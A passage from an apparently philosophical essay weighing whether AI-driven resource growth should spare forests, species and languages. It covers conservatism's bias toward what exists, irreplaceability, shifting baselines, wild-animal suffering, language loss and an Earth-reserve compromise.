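where V measures value and m is the extra margin that the old thing gets for already being there. Someone who simply maximises value sets m at 0, while Nicolson's m was enormous. With m = 0.2, a statue worth 100 should stay unless the new one would be worth more than 120. The rule leaves out the regret, which Cohen thought appropriate even when replacement is the right choice.

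Cohen never said how large m should be. *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber (Harry 2007), quotes him asking readers not to expect an answer on how far people should act on this truth when it conflicts with others. His view therefore gives anyone planning an accumulation period a reason for restraint, but no way to work out how much is justified.

### A bias towards whatever exists

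To a critic, any m above 0 looks like simple attachment to the status quo. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) introduced a way to detect this bias in debates about human enhancement. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad and that decreasing it would also be bad, they are in effect claiming that the present level is about the best possible, and they need to explain why. LessWrong's *Reversal test* uses the example of lifespan. Someone who opposes longer lives should either welcome shorter ones or give a strong reason to think that the current length is ideal.

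The test is a problem for anyone who claims that the Earth now has exactly the right area of forest or number of languages. But Cohen granted that the new statue would be better and still wanted to keep the old one, so he wasn't claiming that the present was ideal. A particular statue or forest also isn't a quantity that can be raised or lowered, so there is no opposite change to consider. Bostrom and Ord themselves accept that people can sometimes justify a preference for the status quo.

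Cohen's view has more trouble with a case in which the sculptor cast the second statue first. Cohen would then have had a reason to keep that one, so his bias depends on which statue existed first, not on anything special about it. His defenders can reply that love is often like this. Parents know that they would have loved different children just as much, and they still wouldn't swap the ones they have. It is much less clear that the same attitude makes sense towards a statue that no one is attached to.

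One can also reject the bias and still accept much of the conclusion. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) proposes that certain features of a thing, or the value based on them, directly warrant conserving it. A thousand-year-old forest would then deserve protection for features such as its age, not because it already exists. This view no longer supports conserving Cohen's newly painted picture, but it keeps the reasons that matter most for old ecosystems and historical records.

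### The woods under the grassland

The chalk grasslands of southern England, with their orchids and blue butterflies, exist because farmers cleared woodland thousands of years ago and grazed animals there. Conservationists now work to keep the trees out. If those first farmers had been strict conservatives, they would have kept the woodland, and the grassland that conservatives now defend would not exist. Strict conservatism would also have prevented many old towns and most farmed landscapes.

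This is consistent, because the bias at any time applies to the things that exist then, and large enough gains can outweigh it. The early farmers may have had a reason to keep their woods but a stronger reason to grow food. Someone today can be glad of the grassland and still think clearing the woods was a loss.

The pace of change also matters. Cohen wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its character, even if some things about it changed. As Pugh and colleagues point out, plumbing and new buildings haven't changed what the college is, but a glass tower in the middle of its main quad would. Grassland plants had centuries to spread across the cleared chalk, but an industrial explosion could cover a region within a few years, leaving no time for anything to adapt.

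The plan to gather resources also differs from the farmers' clearances in that it replaces forests with solar panels and factories, whose products will serve purposes that nobody has chosen yet. This is more like selling a statue for scrap and saving the money for art than like recasting the statue. The money may one day buy many better statues, but for now there is no new statue to compare with the old one.

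Cohen's bias also does little to help recover something already lost. Nebel imagines that we have a fake second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, written by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and can get the lost original back only by destroying the fake. Surely we should destroy it, but a principle that protects existing valuable things supports only keeping the fake. Similarly, if a city that people love has replaced a forest by 2500, Cohen's principle gives its inhabitants a reason to keep the city and no reason to bring the forest back. The principle can protect the forest only if people apply it before the clearing starts.

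### Choosing among irreplaceable things

Every patch of scrub and every umbrella has a unique history. If that were enough to make a thing irreplaceable, AI systems couldn't build anywhere without destroying something irreplaceable. Matthes calls this the proliferation problem and thinks Cohen's view leads to it. If a child steals wild flowers you picked from a field full of equally lovely ones, you can pick more. Each flower may be valuable in itself, but you don't have to regret losing the first bunch.

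Matthes asks what makes a thing valuable before asking whether anything could replace it. A thing is irreplaceable in a meaningful sense only if no candidate substitute would be valuable in the same way. For example, someone who wants a guitar that Jimi Hendrix played could accept any of the guitars he played, but someone who wants the one he played at Woodstock could accept no other. Between these extremes, how hard a thing is to replace depends on how many substitutes there are and how much their value differs from the original's.

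This can change priorities in conservation. Members of a species share an evolutionary history, so one oak can replace another as far as that history is concerned. Matthes also considers a choice between saving one species on a long evolutionary branch of its own and saving four that have close surviving relatives. Saving the four would preserve more species, but the one may take priority if the aim is to preserve distinct evolutionary histories. The tuatara of New Zealand would be a strong candidate under that aim, because it is the last survivor of an order of reptiles that was already old when the dinosaurs died out.

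People using Matthes's method can still disagree about whether a thing is replaceable, because the answer depends on how they describe its value. A developer may see one oak wood among many, while the villagers see the wood where their grandparents met. Matthes requires people to justify the narrower description but offers no formula for choosing between the two.

The method can also go wrong when people apply it to one loss at a time. If a hundred woods are all valuable in the same way, felling the first leaves ninety-nine substitutes, and felling the ninety-ninth still leaves one. Each decision looks acceptable, but together they leave a single wood that nothing can replace. Matthes notes that a thing's resistance to replacement can change as substitutes become available, and it can also change as they disappear. In a period of very fast growth, people would need to decide before the felling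 begins how many woods to keep.

### After a perfect copy

Whether anyone could perfectly copy a forest or revive a language is a technical question. Even if people in 2500 can do it, how much of the loss remains depends on whether their copy continues the history that made the original valuable.

Matthes imagines a world in which your grandfather's ring splits into two rings while you hold it. Both have the same past, so you have no reason to prefer either one. An ordinary replica, however exact, doesn't share that past because it was made separately in a workshop. Living things are more like the splitting ring, because an oak grown from a stored acorn descends from the old oaks and continues their evolutionary history. If a machine assembles a tree's DNA from a digital file, the connection is less direct, and people who agree about oaks and acorns may disagree about whether it is enough.

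| What disappeared | What a perfect copy would restore | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A plant species, regrown from stored seed | The species and, through descent, its evolutionary history | The individual plants, and an unbroken life in the wild |
| An ancient forest, replanted tree for tree | Its species, its beauty and its uses | Its age, and an origin that nobody designed |
| A language, relearned from recordings | Its words and grammar, and a community of speakers | The unbroken line from parents to children |
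| A manuscript, reprinted from scans | The text | The pages its author wrote on |
| A sacred site, rebuilt nearby | Somewhere to gather and teach | The place the ancestors used |

The last column matters more for some things than for others. A historian who needs a manuscript only for its text loses little if good scans survive. For the sacred site, the missing part may be most of what people cared about. Matthes argues that historic objects give us a connection with the past that would otherwise be impossible, and nobody can manufacture that connection once the object is gone. A copy does nothing for the animals that died in the clearing or for people who spent their lives without their language.

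To apply the rule above with invented numbers, suppose an ancient forest is worth 100, and 30 of this depends on its age and origin. AI systems clear it, use the land for centuries and then replant it perfectly. Someone who ignores history values the copy at 100, so any gain from using the land makes the clearing worthwhile. Someone who cares about history values the copy at 70 and requires a gain of more than 30. If they also accept Cohen's bias, with m = 0.2, they require more than 50.

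These are finite amounts, so a large enough gain would justify clearing the forest on any of these views except Nicolson's. But the relevant gain is only what the AI systems get from this land beyond what they could get by building elsewhere. That might be a great deal if the first factories could stand only where the forest is, but if a desert would do almost as well, it may be no more than saving the cost of some longer power lines.

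## The view that the losses distort the later choice

Weighing a forest against the gain from clearing it takes sound judgement and a full set of options. The plan to gather resources first leaves the final weighing to people around 2500, whom the clearing will also have affected. It may have removed things they would have chosen, helped some of their aims far more than others, destroyed evidence they needed and changed what they consider normal. The plan postpones the decision so that it can be made well, so someone can worry about these effects and still believe that wealth could make up for any single loss.

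### Ends that nobody can choose any more

Supporters of the long reflection, in which humanity would debate its future before doing anything irrevocable, have described what should still be intact when it begins. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a passage from *The Precipice* quoted in the newsletter post *For A Deep Reflection*, imagines people who have made themselves safe and are "free to contemplate the range of futures that lie open before us". MacAskill, in extracts in Robin Hanson's review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), more specifically wants to keep options as open as possible, increase cultural and political diversity if possible, and protect free speech. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) also wants many moral points of view to flourish in the meantime.

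If the forest peoples of the Amazon disappear before then, a later conclusion that they should have been free to keep living there will come too late for them, as it would for the frog in the cleared valley.

One reply is that every path closes some options. The Effective Altruism Forum's article *Long reflection* reports the criticism that removing nearly all existential risk would itself require large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, global government and the enhancement of human minds. People were supposed to leave those decisions for the reflection. Growth also opens options. Nobody in 1700 could choose to eradicate smallpox, and a society that keeps every forest but stays poor may have fewer choices overall than a rich one that has cleared half of its forests.

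But counting options leaves out how long each one lasts. People can turn an ancient forest into a factory site in any later century, but they can't turn the site back into an ancient forest. *Hard to reverse decisions destroy option value* deals with choices like this, where it is easier to leave the present situation than to return to it. If people keep a forest they turn out to have no use for, they lose only some time, but if they clear one they later want, they can't correct the mistake. So the less sure they are of their values, the more reason they have to keep the forest.

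This reason is weaker when waiting means giving up a lot, and the critics are right that people can't keep everything. But if the factories could go somewhere else, people can have the new options without losing the old one.

### Equal shares, unequal results

Mira and Tomas each own half of the world's resources. Mira wants as many flourishing lives as possible, and her half can support a million. Tomas wants one living language community to continue. Resources then grow 1,000-fold, and each still owns half.

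| | Before growth | After growth, if the community survives | After growth, if it is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of resources each owns | Half | Half | Half |
| Lives Mira can support | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Language communities of the kind Tomas wants | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Even in the middle column, growth doesn't give Tomas more of what he wants, though it doesn't harm him. In the last column, the speakers have lost their valley to a solar farm and scattered, and their children speak another language. Tomas is 1,000 times richer but has nothing he wanted, a loss that measuring flexible influence doesn't capture.

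One person could also hold both aims and be unsure how to rank them. By the time this person had finished a long reflection, growth would have made one aim 1,000 times easier to satisfy and the other impossible. They would choose more lives, and the choice might seem to result from their reflection even though growth had already removed the alternative.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a related effect of abundance. As people become richer, they satisfy the wants that need only modest resources, and the rest of their wealth goes to wants for which more is always better. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, who wrote the essay, doubted that this would make very rich people altruistic, because a want without limit may be for galaxies to collect or for ever more shrines to oneself. They estimated that billionaires give away only about 6% of the income their wealth could produce.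 Tomas wants his community to continue and has no use for more resources once it is secure, so people who always want more of something will tend to accumulate more than he does.

Political philosophers had a similar dispute about John Rawls. Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their place in society or their aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that his principles guarantee everyone a minimum of "all-purpose means", including income and wealth, for pursuing whatever their interests turn out to be. Flexible influence is a similar idea on a larger scale. Thomas Nagel objected that such means help individuals with private projects much more than they help people whose idea of a good life depends on a certain kind of community. János Kis, in *Behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that these goods aren't neutral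 between people's preferences, as Rawls's contract requires them to be.

The best reply is that neutrality does not require equal results. The political philosopher Alan Patten distinguishes neutrality of effects and of intentions from neutrality of treatment, which requires institutions to accommodate rival views of the good life equally. A state can treat two religions alike even if one dies out. If the speakers in the valley had gradually taken up another language because they preferred it, Tomas could be sad without having been treated unfairly. But here other people's AI systems took the valley. An arrangement that protects everything Mira needs but not the one thing Tomas cares about does not accommodate them equally.

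Tomas might also make a deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that people with opposed values, such as deep ecologists and animal welfarists, can often both do better by bargaining than by fighting. Suppose that sparing the valley would reduce Mira's final resources by 1%, leaving her enough to support 990 million lives. Tomas needs very little of his own half, so he could promise her nine tenths of it in exchange for sparing the valley. She could then support 1.89 billion lives, and he would keep his community.

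This is a very good deal for both, but they have to make it while the community exists, and Tomas has to know by then what he wants. The plan to choose later is meant for people who don't yet know what they want. Someone who would discover in 2400 that living languages matter more to them than almost anything else can't ask in 2040 for one to be kept alive. Their AI system could guess that they might come to care about this and buy protection in advance, but it would be spending resources on an aim its owner has never expressed.

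### Other people's lives as evidence

People deciding how to live can reason from principles and also look at how others have lived. A community that has raised children, settled quarrels and cared for its old people in its own way for centuries provides evidence about what that way of life is like. John Stuart Mill called for different "experiments of living" partly for this reason. If many such ways of life end during the accumulation period, the deliberators will know less than people could have known at the start.

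Some of this knowledge is practical. According to *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research*, people who lose local knowledge of plants and places may be less able to cope when their environment changes. Other evidence is relevant to the deliberation itself. In Tuyuca, a language of the north-western Amazon, speakers reporting an event choose a verb ending that shows how they know about it, such as by seeing it or hearing about it from someone else. People designing a centuries-long debate might want to know whether this habit makes speakers more careful with the truth. They could learn much more about this by living among speakers than by reading a grammar.

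The lost evidence may be redundant, because someone who has studied 3,000 ways of life may learn little from one more, especially if it resembles its neighbours. But the communities most vulnerable to growth are small and isolated ones, which are also the most likely to have worked things out independently. The man at Tanaru may have known nothing that would have surprised an anthropologist, but nobody can check. If communities keep giving up their languages at the current rate, deliberators will face many more such cases.

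Better reasoning may also compensate for missing evidence. Forethought expects that advanced AI could let each person run billions of processes of reflection from different starting points, each simulating millions of years of thought. AI systems might also raise considerations that no human has thought of. Such reasoners could infer a great deal from a few fragments and might imagine ways of life that nobody has tried. They still couldn't work out from first principles what the man at Tanaru valued or whether his people had been happy.

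How much such gaps matter depends on whether careful reasoners would reach the same conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that they would. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted only the greatest total happiness, might disagree about what happiness is and which experiences contain the most of it. If there is no objective answer, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect the two to agree.

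If reasoners from different cultures would eventually reach the same conclusions, losing a culture removes some evidence, and the remaining cultures will probably supply most of what is missing. If they would not, the loss also removes a starting point, and some conclusions may have been reachable only from there. More intelligence can't make up for that, because the remaining deliberators have made no mistake for it to correct. This also makes it harder to show that they will choose badly. They may choose well by their own standards, and the complaint then comes from the people whose view is missing.

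MacAskill accepts that protecting many cultures may require limits on competition between societies, such as rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to enforce such limits might itself lock in everyone's values, which the long reflection is supposed to prevent.

### Growing up with less

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly noticed that researchers tended to treat the fish stocks they saw at the start of their careers as the natural state and to measure later decline from there, so each generation started from a lower point. Soga and Gaston (2018), in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, define this more generally as a gradual change in what people accept as the normal condition of nature, caused by a lack of experience, memory or knowledge of its past.

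In the upper Gulf of California, where fishery resources had fallen by at least 60% in fifty years, young fishers named only about a quarter as many depleted species and sites as old ones did. In a Yorkshire village, younger residents were less aware than older ones of how the numbers of common birds had changed. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, 73% of older fishermen who used beach nets recognised that one species of shark was overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare.

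The broadest test so far is Soga and Gaston's *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2024). They collected 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of how people of different ages saw their environment. People have a higher baseline if they regard a richer environment as normal or see more deterioration from the past.

| Subject | Measures | Older people had higher baselines | Unclear | Younger people had higher baselines |
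|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 11 | 7 |
| Depletion of natural resources | 23 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of biodiversity | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 77 | 55 | 13 | 9 |

Older people had higher baselines in 71% of measures, or 86% if the unclear cases are left out. The pattern held in rich and poor countries, but only five measures dealt with biodiversity, and about four fifths of all measures came from people such as farmers and fishers. Soga and Gaston counted only the direction of each result, so the percentages don't show how far baselines have moved. They also warn that older people may misremember, and that researchers may not have published studies that found no difference.

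Another difficulty is that many of the studies asked people how much had changed. A 70-year-old has lived through more change than a 20-year-old and may report more of it without either of them being wrong. The beginners at Arraial do Cabo are better evidence because they had a false belief about the shark.

In a newer test, *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, Fernandes da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) compared two communities in north-eastern Brazil, one beside a degraded forest and the other beside a forest that a sugar company guards. They asked 210 residents whether each of ten medicinal trees and shrubs had become easier or harder to find since their childhood or first contact with it. They expected old and young people's answers to differ more beside the degraded forest, but answers were fairly stable across ages. Perhaps the young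 had learned about the past from their elders, or perhaps everyone was old enough to have seen most of the decline. Residents' networks for teaching one another about the plants also looked more resilient beside the guarded forest, so protecting a forest may help preserve knowledge of it.

Lower baselines can affect decisions as well as beliefs. Soga and Gaston describe pine forests in Arizona that had become unusually dense after people kept fire out of them for a century. When researchers asked about thinning the trees to restore the forest, people living nearby were less willing to agree, possibly because they were used to a dense forest. On the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, planners based conservation targets on present-day data alone, although people had been affecting the area since before the 16th century. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting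 baseline syndrome on conservation*, advise planners to allow for shifted baselines when they use local knowledge to set targets.

If people in 2500 have never seen a wild forest and are perfectly content, they might be content because they lost nothing that mattered, or because they have nothing to compare their lives with. We would expect contentment in both cases, so it gives us almost no reason to believe one explanation over the other. MacAskill made a similar point about values on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people today would be congratulating themselves on their moral progress.

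The same caution applies to a world that never had an industrial explosion. Its people might be content despite diseases that a richer society would have cured, but their contentment wouldn't show that restraint had been right. Baselines can also rise, so people who grow up with great wealth may find our lives unbearable to think about. Because people adapt to the world they live in, their later satisfaction is a poor guide to whether growth or restraint was the better choice.

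Good records might correct for this. Soga and Gaston suggest that virtual reality could give people a vivid sense of past environments, though they note that providing information often has only limited and short-lived effects. If medicine keeps some of today's people alive until 2500, a few of the deliberators will have swum over living reefs themselves, but their memories will be nearly five centuries old, and younger people will have to decide how far to trust them.

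## The view that some of these changes are not losses

The views so far all treat the disappearance of a living reef as bad, even if wealth can make up for it. Other people think that a world with fewer wild animals might be better, since most fish that hatch on a reef starve or are eaten within days. Some also think that nothing bad happens when a community freely adopts a new language and gives up the old one. If they are right, an accumulation period could destroy much less of value than it seems to, and might even do some good.

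### Two million eggs, two adults

The philosopher Oscar Horta (2010), in *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes*, starts from the way animals reproduce. Elephants have few calves and put years of care into each one. A cod may lay several million eggs and leave them. Biologists call the first strategy K-selection and the second r-selection, after two terms in a standard equation for population growth:

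dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of animals, r is how fast they would multiply in an empty habitat, and K is the number the habitat can support. When N reaches K, growth stops. From then on, however many eggs a female lays, on average two of her young survive to replace her and her mate, and the rest die before they can breed.

Horta accepts that many species mix the two strategies. But r-selection is the norm among invertebrates and common among fish and amphibians, and these groups together far outnumber mammals and birds. He argues that if the typical animal has almost no time for pleasure before a painful death, there is far more suffering than happiness in nature.

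He illustrated this with the cod of the Gulf of Maine, using figures he considered very conservative. A million adults each lay two million eggs. Each egg has a one-in-ten chance of becoming a young fish, each young fish has a one-in-ten chance of being able to feel anything, and each suffers for ten seconds as it dies. That comes to 200 billion seconds, or about 6,300 years of suffering, every time the cod breed. (Only females lay eggs, which would halve the figure, but he also assumed an average weight of 33.7 kg, which he knew was too high and which makes the number of fish too low.)

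This total leaves out the adults. If cod breed once a year, a million adults live a combined million years between breeding seasons, or 100,000 years after applying the same one-in-ten chance that they feel anything. In this example, happiness outweighs suffering if an average moment of adult life is more than about 6% as good as a moment of dying is bad. But if the young suffer for three minutes instead of ten seconds, suffering outweighs happiness even if adult life is as good as dying is bad. Nobody knows how long the young suffer or how much adult cod enjoy their lives.

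In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2009), Brian Tomasik writes that he would give up several years of life to avoid the average death in the wild, so he doubts that animals living less than about three years have good lives overall. He concludes that preventing animals from existing may sometimes be the most humane option. Many vegetarians already reason this way about a broiler chicken, which they think would be better off never existing than spending 45 days in a crowded shed.

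Even on this view, clearing land can make things worse. Tomasik notes that suffering increases if a species with a shorter life and more offspring that die young replaces a native one. A half-cleared forest that has lost its monkeys and filled up with rats and flies could be worse than the intact forest, even for someone who would prefer no forest at all. Tomasik also warns against being too eager to eliminate ecosystems, partly because many people value wilderness and would turn against the cause.

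### A superintelligence that minimises suffering

*Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems powerful enough to remake ecosystems or harvest most of the Sun's light. Harvesting that much light would leave the Earth dark unless the systems chose to spare it. Drescher favours "asymmetric antifrustrationism", the view that creating a being who will suffer is bad, but failing to create a happy one is not. On this view, an empty valley is no worse for lacking animals that might have enjoyed living there.

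Drescher argues that an AI with these values could still expand and gather resources as aggressively as its rivals, because the energy it captures can't support new suffering, whereas life might one day evolve again in an untouched solar system. Most of the other views would have AI systems give up some growth to protect the Earth's wildlife, but on this view they may not need to give up any.

Drescher worries more about how a rich civilisation might use its wealth. An AI studying how civilisations arise might simulate the last 500 million years of evolution in detail. If the simulated animals could feel, a million runs would contain as much animal experience as 500 trillion years of the present biosphere. That is the high end of the range, and a simulation that modelled only a few minds closely might contain less experience than the Earth does now. Settlers could also spread wild ecosystems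 to other planets. By the same logic, rebuilding lost ecosystems in 2500 would restart the harm that clearing them had stopped.

### Mayflies and baby turtles

All of this depends first on which animals can feel. In *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications*, Sandler and Palmer (2025) report general agreement that all mammals and birds can, and strong evidence that reptiles, amphibians, bony fish and cephalopods such as octopuses can too. Whether insects can feel is contested, and most animals are smaller and simpler than insects.

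The best-studied nematode, a tiny worm, has 302 neurons, against about 86 billion in a person. If an animal's feelings matter in proportion to its number of neurons, the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ nematodes in the world's soils matter as much as 1.8 trillion people. The total falls to about 6,000 people if feelings matter in proportion to the square of the number of neurons. No experiment has shown which assumption to use, or whether to use neurons at all, so a total for the whole biosphere depends mostly on which assumption is chosen.

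Theory doesn't settle whether wild animals' lives are bad either. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published an apparent proof that evolution makes suffering exceed enjoyment. In 2019 Ng and Zach Groff found a mistake in it, and the corrected model allows either result. The model assumes that suffering uses some of the body's resources. If nearly every newborn dies the same painful death, intense pain uses a lot of those resources and brings little benefit, so natural selection may favour milder pain.

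A 2026 post, *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, finds this plausible for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and gain little by protecting an injured leg. It is less plausible for sea turtles. Most hatchlings die, but the survivors need their limbs for another 50 to 80 years, so pain that teaches them to avoid injury is useful, and it can't evolve to start only after the dangerous early period. Hunger can't fade with repetition, because an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food.

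Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, object that writers on this subject list the miseries of wild animals and neglect their pleasures. Even a slow death from a predator usually takes minutes, and it may hurt less than it appears to. Rats exposed to cats become less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks opioids reverses the effect. Constant terror would damage an animal's health, so a watchful deer may be cautious without being afraid all day. These are good reasons to doubt that a deer's life is bad, but they apply much less to a fish that dies in its first week. Browning and Veit want both sides to replace intuitions with measurements.

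Even firm evidence that most wild lives are bad would be decisive only for people who think welfare is all that matters. Sandler and Palmer describe a pluralist alternative, in which ecosystems also have cultural, historical and scientific value that cannot be converted into animal welfare. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston goes further in *Naturalizing and systematizing evil*. He accepts that the harm to individual animals is real, but treats struggle as essential to the process that generates new forms of life.

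Sandler and Palmer also point out that if wild animals' lives are bad, nobody can improve them and welfare comes first, then the huge decline in wild vertebrates over the past 50 years looks like good news. They regard this implication as close to a refutation, though someone firmly opposed to suffering could accept it. For a pluralist, the decline may have prevented many bad lives and still have been a great loss.

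### The father who spoke Dahalo

The argument about culture rests only on the claim that people are free to leave their old way of life, not on the claim that it was bad. In 1992 the journal *Language* published *Endangered Languages*, a set of essays by Ken Hale, Michael Krauss and colleagues. Krauss warned that 90% of the world's languages might be dead or doomed within a century, and compared the danger with the extinction of species. Hale described Damin, a special language that initiated men learned on Mornington Island in Australia. Its last fluent user had already died. Damin had only about 200 words, chosen so that its users could express almost any idea.

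The phonetician Peter Ladefoged replied in the same journal that year with *Another View of Endangered Languages*. He thought linguists should describe the facts and leave the decision to speakers. He reported that many young Toda people in southern India respected their ancestors but also wanted to be part of modern India, and accepted that this would mean giving up the daily use of their language. In Kenya, Ladefoged asked a speaker of Dahalo, a language with a few hundred speakers, whether his teenage sons spoke it. The father smiled as he said they didn't. He was proud that they had been to school and knew things he did not. Ladefoged didn't feel entitled to tell him he was wrong.

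Later writers made this argument more strongly. In *The Cosmopolitan Tongue* (2009), the linguist John McWhorter saw the death of languages as a symptom of people coming together, and feared that the alternative was to leave small groups isolated and without modern medicine. He thought that what disappears with a language is mainly its beauty as a system, since a culture can continue in another language. Kenan Malik argued in *Let Them Die* (2000) that languages exist so that people can communicate, and that most of those that die do so because their speakers want a better life. On this view, people deliberating in 2500 may wish they had more languages to learn from, but that gives them no right to decide which language a Kenyan father teaches his sons.

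This argument is persuasive where speakers chose to give up their language, but often they didn't choose. The US Department of the Interior reported in 2024 that the federal government ran or supported 417 boarding schools for Native American children between 1819 and 1969, and that at least 973 children died in them. The schools discouraged or prevented children from using their own languages, and Verdena Parker's generation of Hupa speakers grew up under this system. In Canada, the Truth and Reconciliation Commission found in 2015 that at least 150,000 Indigenous children had passed through residential schools, where staff commonly punished them for speaking their languages. Malik accepted that suppressing a language, as Turkey did with Kurdish, violates its speakers' rights. He thought such cases were the minority, but no one has counted how many languages disappeared mainly through force.

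Some parents give up a language because it marks their children as poor or backward, a choice that is neither forced nor entirely free. Nancy Dorian, who had studied the last Gaelic speakers in Scottish fishing villages, made this point in a 1993 reply to Ladefoged. She observed that the first generation to feel secure in the wider society is often the first to want the lost language back, so the Dahalo speaker's grandchildren may regret the loss even though his sons never noticed it.

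The sons benefited from learning Swahili, but they might have learned Dahalo too. Many children grow up with two or three languages, although a very small one takes effort to keep up when school and work happen in another. Good machine translation could reduce the pressure to switch, since a patient could then see a doctor without sharing a language. If speakers still switched, that would be better evidence of a free choice than most past cases provide. Ladefoged's argument doesn't apply to speakers who lose their valley to a solar farm and are scattered among people who speak something else.

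### Waiting while the harm continues

Even with so much in doubt, keeping everything as it is may not be neutral. People who leave a forest standing can still clear it later, but if the animals in it have bad lives, no later decision can undo their suffering during 500 years of waiting.

This doesn't automatically favour clearing. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a forest's animals have bad lives on balance, totalling minus one unit of welfare a year, and a 30% chance that they have good ones, totalling plus one. The deliberators expect to learn which after 500 years, and the forest could last another 10,000 after that. Waiting lowers expected welfare by 0.4 units a year, or 200 in all. They then keep the forest only if the lives are good, so the expected gain from having waited is 30% of 10,000, or 3,000 units. They should therefore keep the forest for now, even though they think its animals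 would probably be better off not existing. The table shows how this result changes with the assumptions. All the numbers are invented and cover only animal welfare.

| Assumption | Keeping instead of clearing, first 500 years | Next 10,000 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deliberators learn the answer and act on it | −200 | +3,000 | +2,800 |
| They never learn the answer, and clear the forest after 500 years | −200 | 0 | −200 |
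| Happy lives add no value, as on Drescher's view | −350 | 0 | −350 |
| They could rebuild a cleared forest perfectly | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Animals or people just as happy could live there instead | −200 | 0 | −200 |

The last row is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep forests for the sake of animal happiness. According to the post on evolutionary arguments, there are better ways to make the most of the future than spreading wild ecosystems, even if happiness outweighs suffering in them. A very rich society could probably produce more happiness on the same land. The reason to keep this particular forest then has to be its species, its history or people's attachment to it. These need to be worth only 200 to 350 units to reverse the results in the lower rows, and someone who cares about them might easily value them at more than that.

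The same post argues that even people convinced that suffering dominates should not campaign to destroy the rainforest, because they might be wrong, the side effects are hard to predict, and acting alone on something everyone shares would break a norm that protects them too.

The lives of a forest's animals can also change even if people keep the forest. Animals have adapted to particular temperatures, diseases and competitors, so random changes to those conditions are more likely to harm them than to help. A reserve in the middle of an industrial explosion might preserve every species while leaving most of its animals worse off. People could use the waiting time to reduce the harm, for example with the vaccination and fertility control that advocates already propose. They could also keep a smaller forest. Suffering falls roughly in proportion to the number of animals, but a fraction of the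 area may be enough for many of the species.

Outsiders have no right to preserve a culture or to end it, so "keep it now and end it later" misdescribes the choice. A government that held a community in isolation so that people in 2500 could learn from it would be taking away the freedom that Ladefoged defended. A child there who died of a curable disease would gain nothing from a wiser decision later. Outsiders can leave the land alone, pay for schools in both languages if parents want them, and let people come and go. Leaving the man at Tanaru alone respected his choice to avoid contact, but doing the same to a village that had asked for a clinic would disregard what its people wanted.

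## The view that sparing the Earth costs little

Leaving a valley undeveloped is a big sacrifice only if no other place would serve as well. Supporters of an Earth reserve doubt that AI systems would need the valley for long, because the Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass and receives less than a billionth of its light. If they are right, people rarely have to choose between growth and preservation.

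### One wish for the universe

In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) develop the idea of an Earth reserve in detail. They imagine a genie that can do anything physically possible but cannot reason about morality. It will grant humanity a single wish about what to do with the universe. People might ask it to rearrange matter to produce as much as possible of something good, such as happiness, or a mixture of happiness and biodiversity. Baum and Owe call this radical optimisation.

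The genie might begin with the people who made the wish, because evolution shaped human bodies for reproduction and they are probably not the best possible arrangement of their atoms by any moral standard. This leads to what Baum and Owe call the Difficult Question, which is whether we should replace humans with something superior in every morally relevant way if we could, and if all humans would die as a result. They ask the same about all life on Earth.

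Someone who thinks that we should always make things better, and that being human doesn't in itself give anyone special worth, has reason to accept the replacement. Others think it unfair to ask people to bring about the deaths of everyone they love, or believe that what already exists is worth keeping. A person with Cohen's bias toward what already exists could agree that the replacement would be better and still refuse it.

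Under the Earth-Cosmos Binary, people would preserve the Earth and some of the space around it for humans and other existing life, and would radically optimise the rest of the reachable universe. This gives each side most of what it wants. Baum and Owe leave open where to draw the boundary, what to optimise for outside it and what to do inside it.

The compromise works because the two sides need such unequal amounts of space. The Sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, which is one of at least a hundred billion galaxies, so the optimisers would give up very little. The preservers would lose the chance to spread beyond the boundary, but so far humans have sent only five probes towards interstellar space. Baum and Owe also hope that the arrangement could prevent a war between people who want to build humanity's successors and people who fear them. (An article with the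 same title came out in the journal *Futures* in April 2026 under Baum's name alone, according to Baum's *Publications*.)

Baum and Owe consider objections from both directions. A committed optimiser can say that if turning a desert into a forest improves it, then turning the Earth into something better improves it too. Baum and Owe have some sympathy with this and admit they can't rule it out. Other people would leave the whole universe as it is, because they value natural processes even where nothing lives. Baum and Owe find this much less convincing. They think making dead planets more like the Earth is clearly good, while turning the Earth into another dead planet would be almost unthinkable.

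One might also doubt that a boundary is needed, since optimised beings could perhaps live among us and keep humans as pets. Baum and Owe reply that beings who liked having us around would probably enjoy us more on an intact Earth, much as we enjoy animals in a wildlife reserve.

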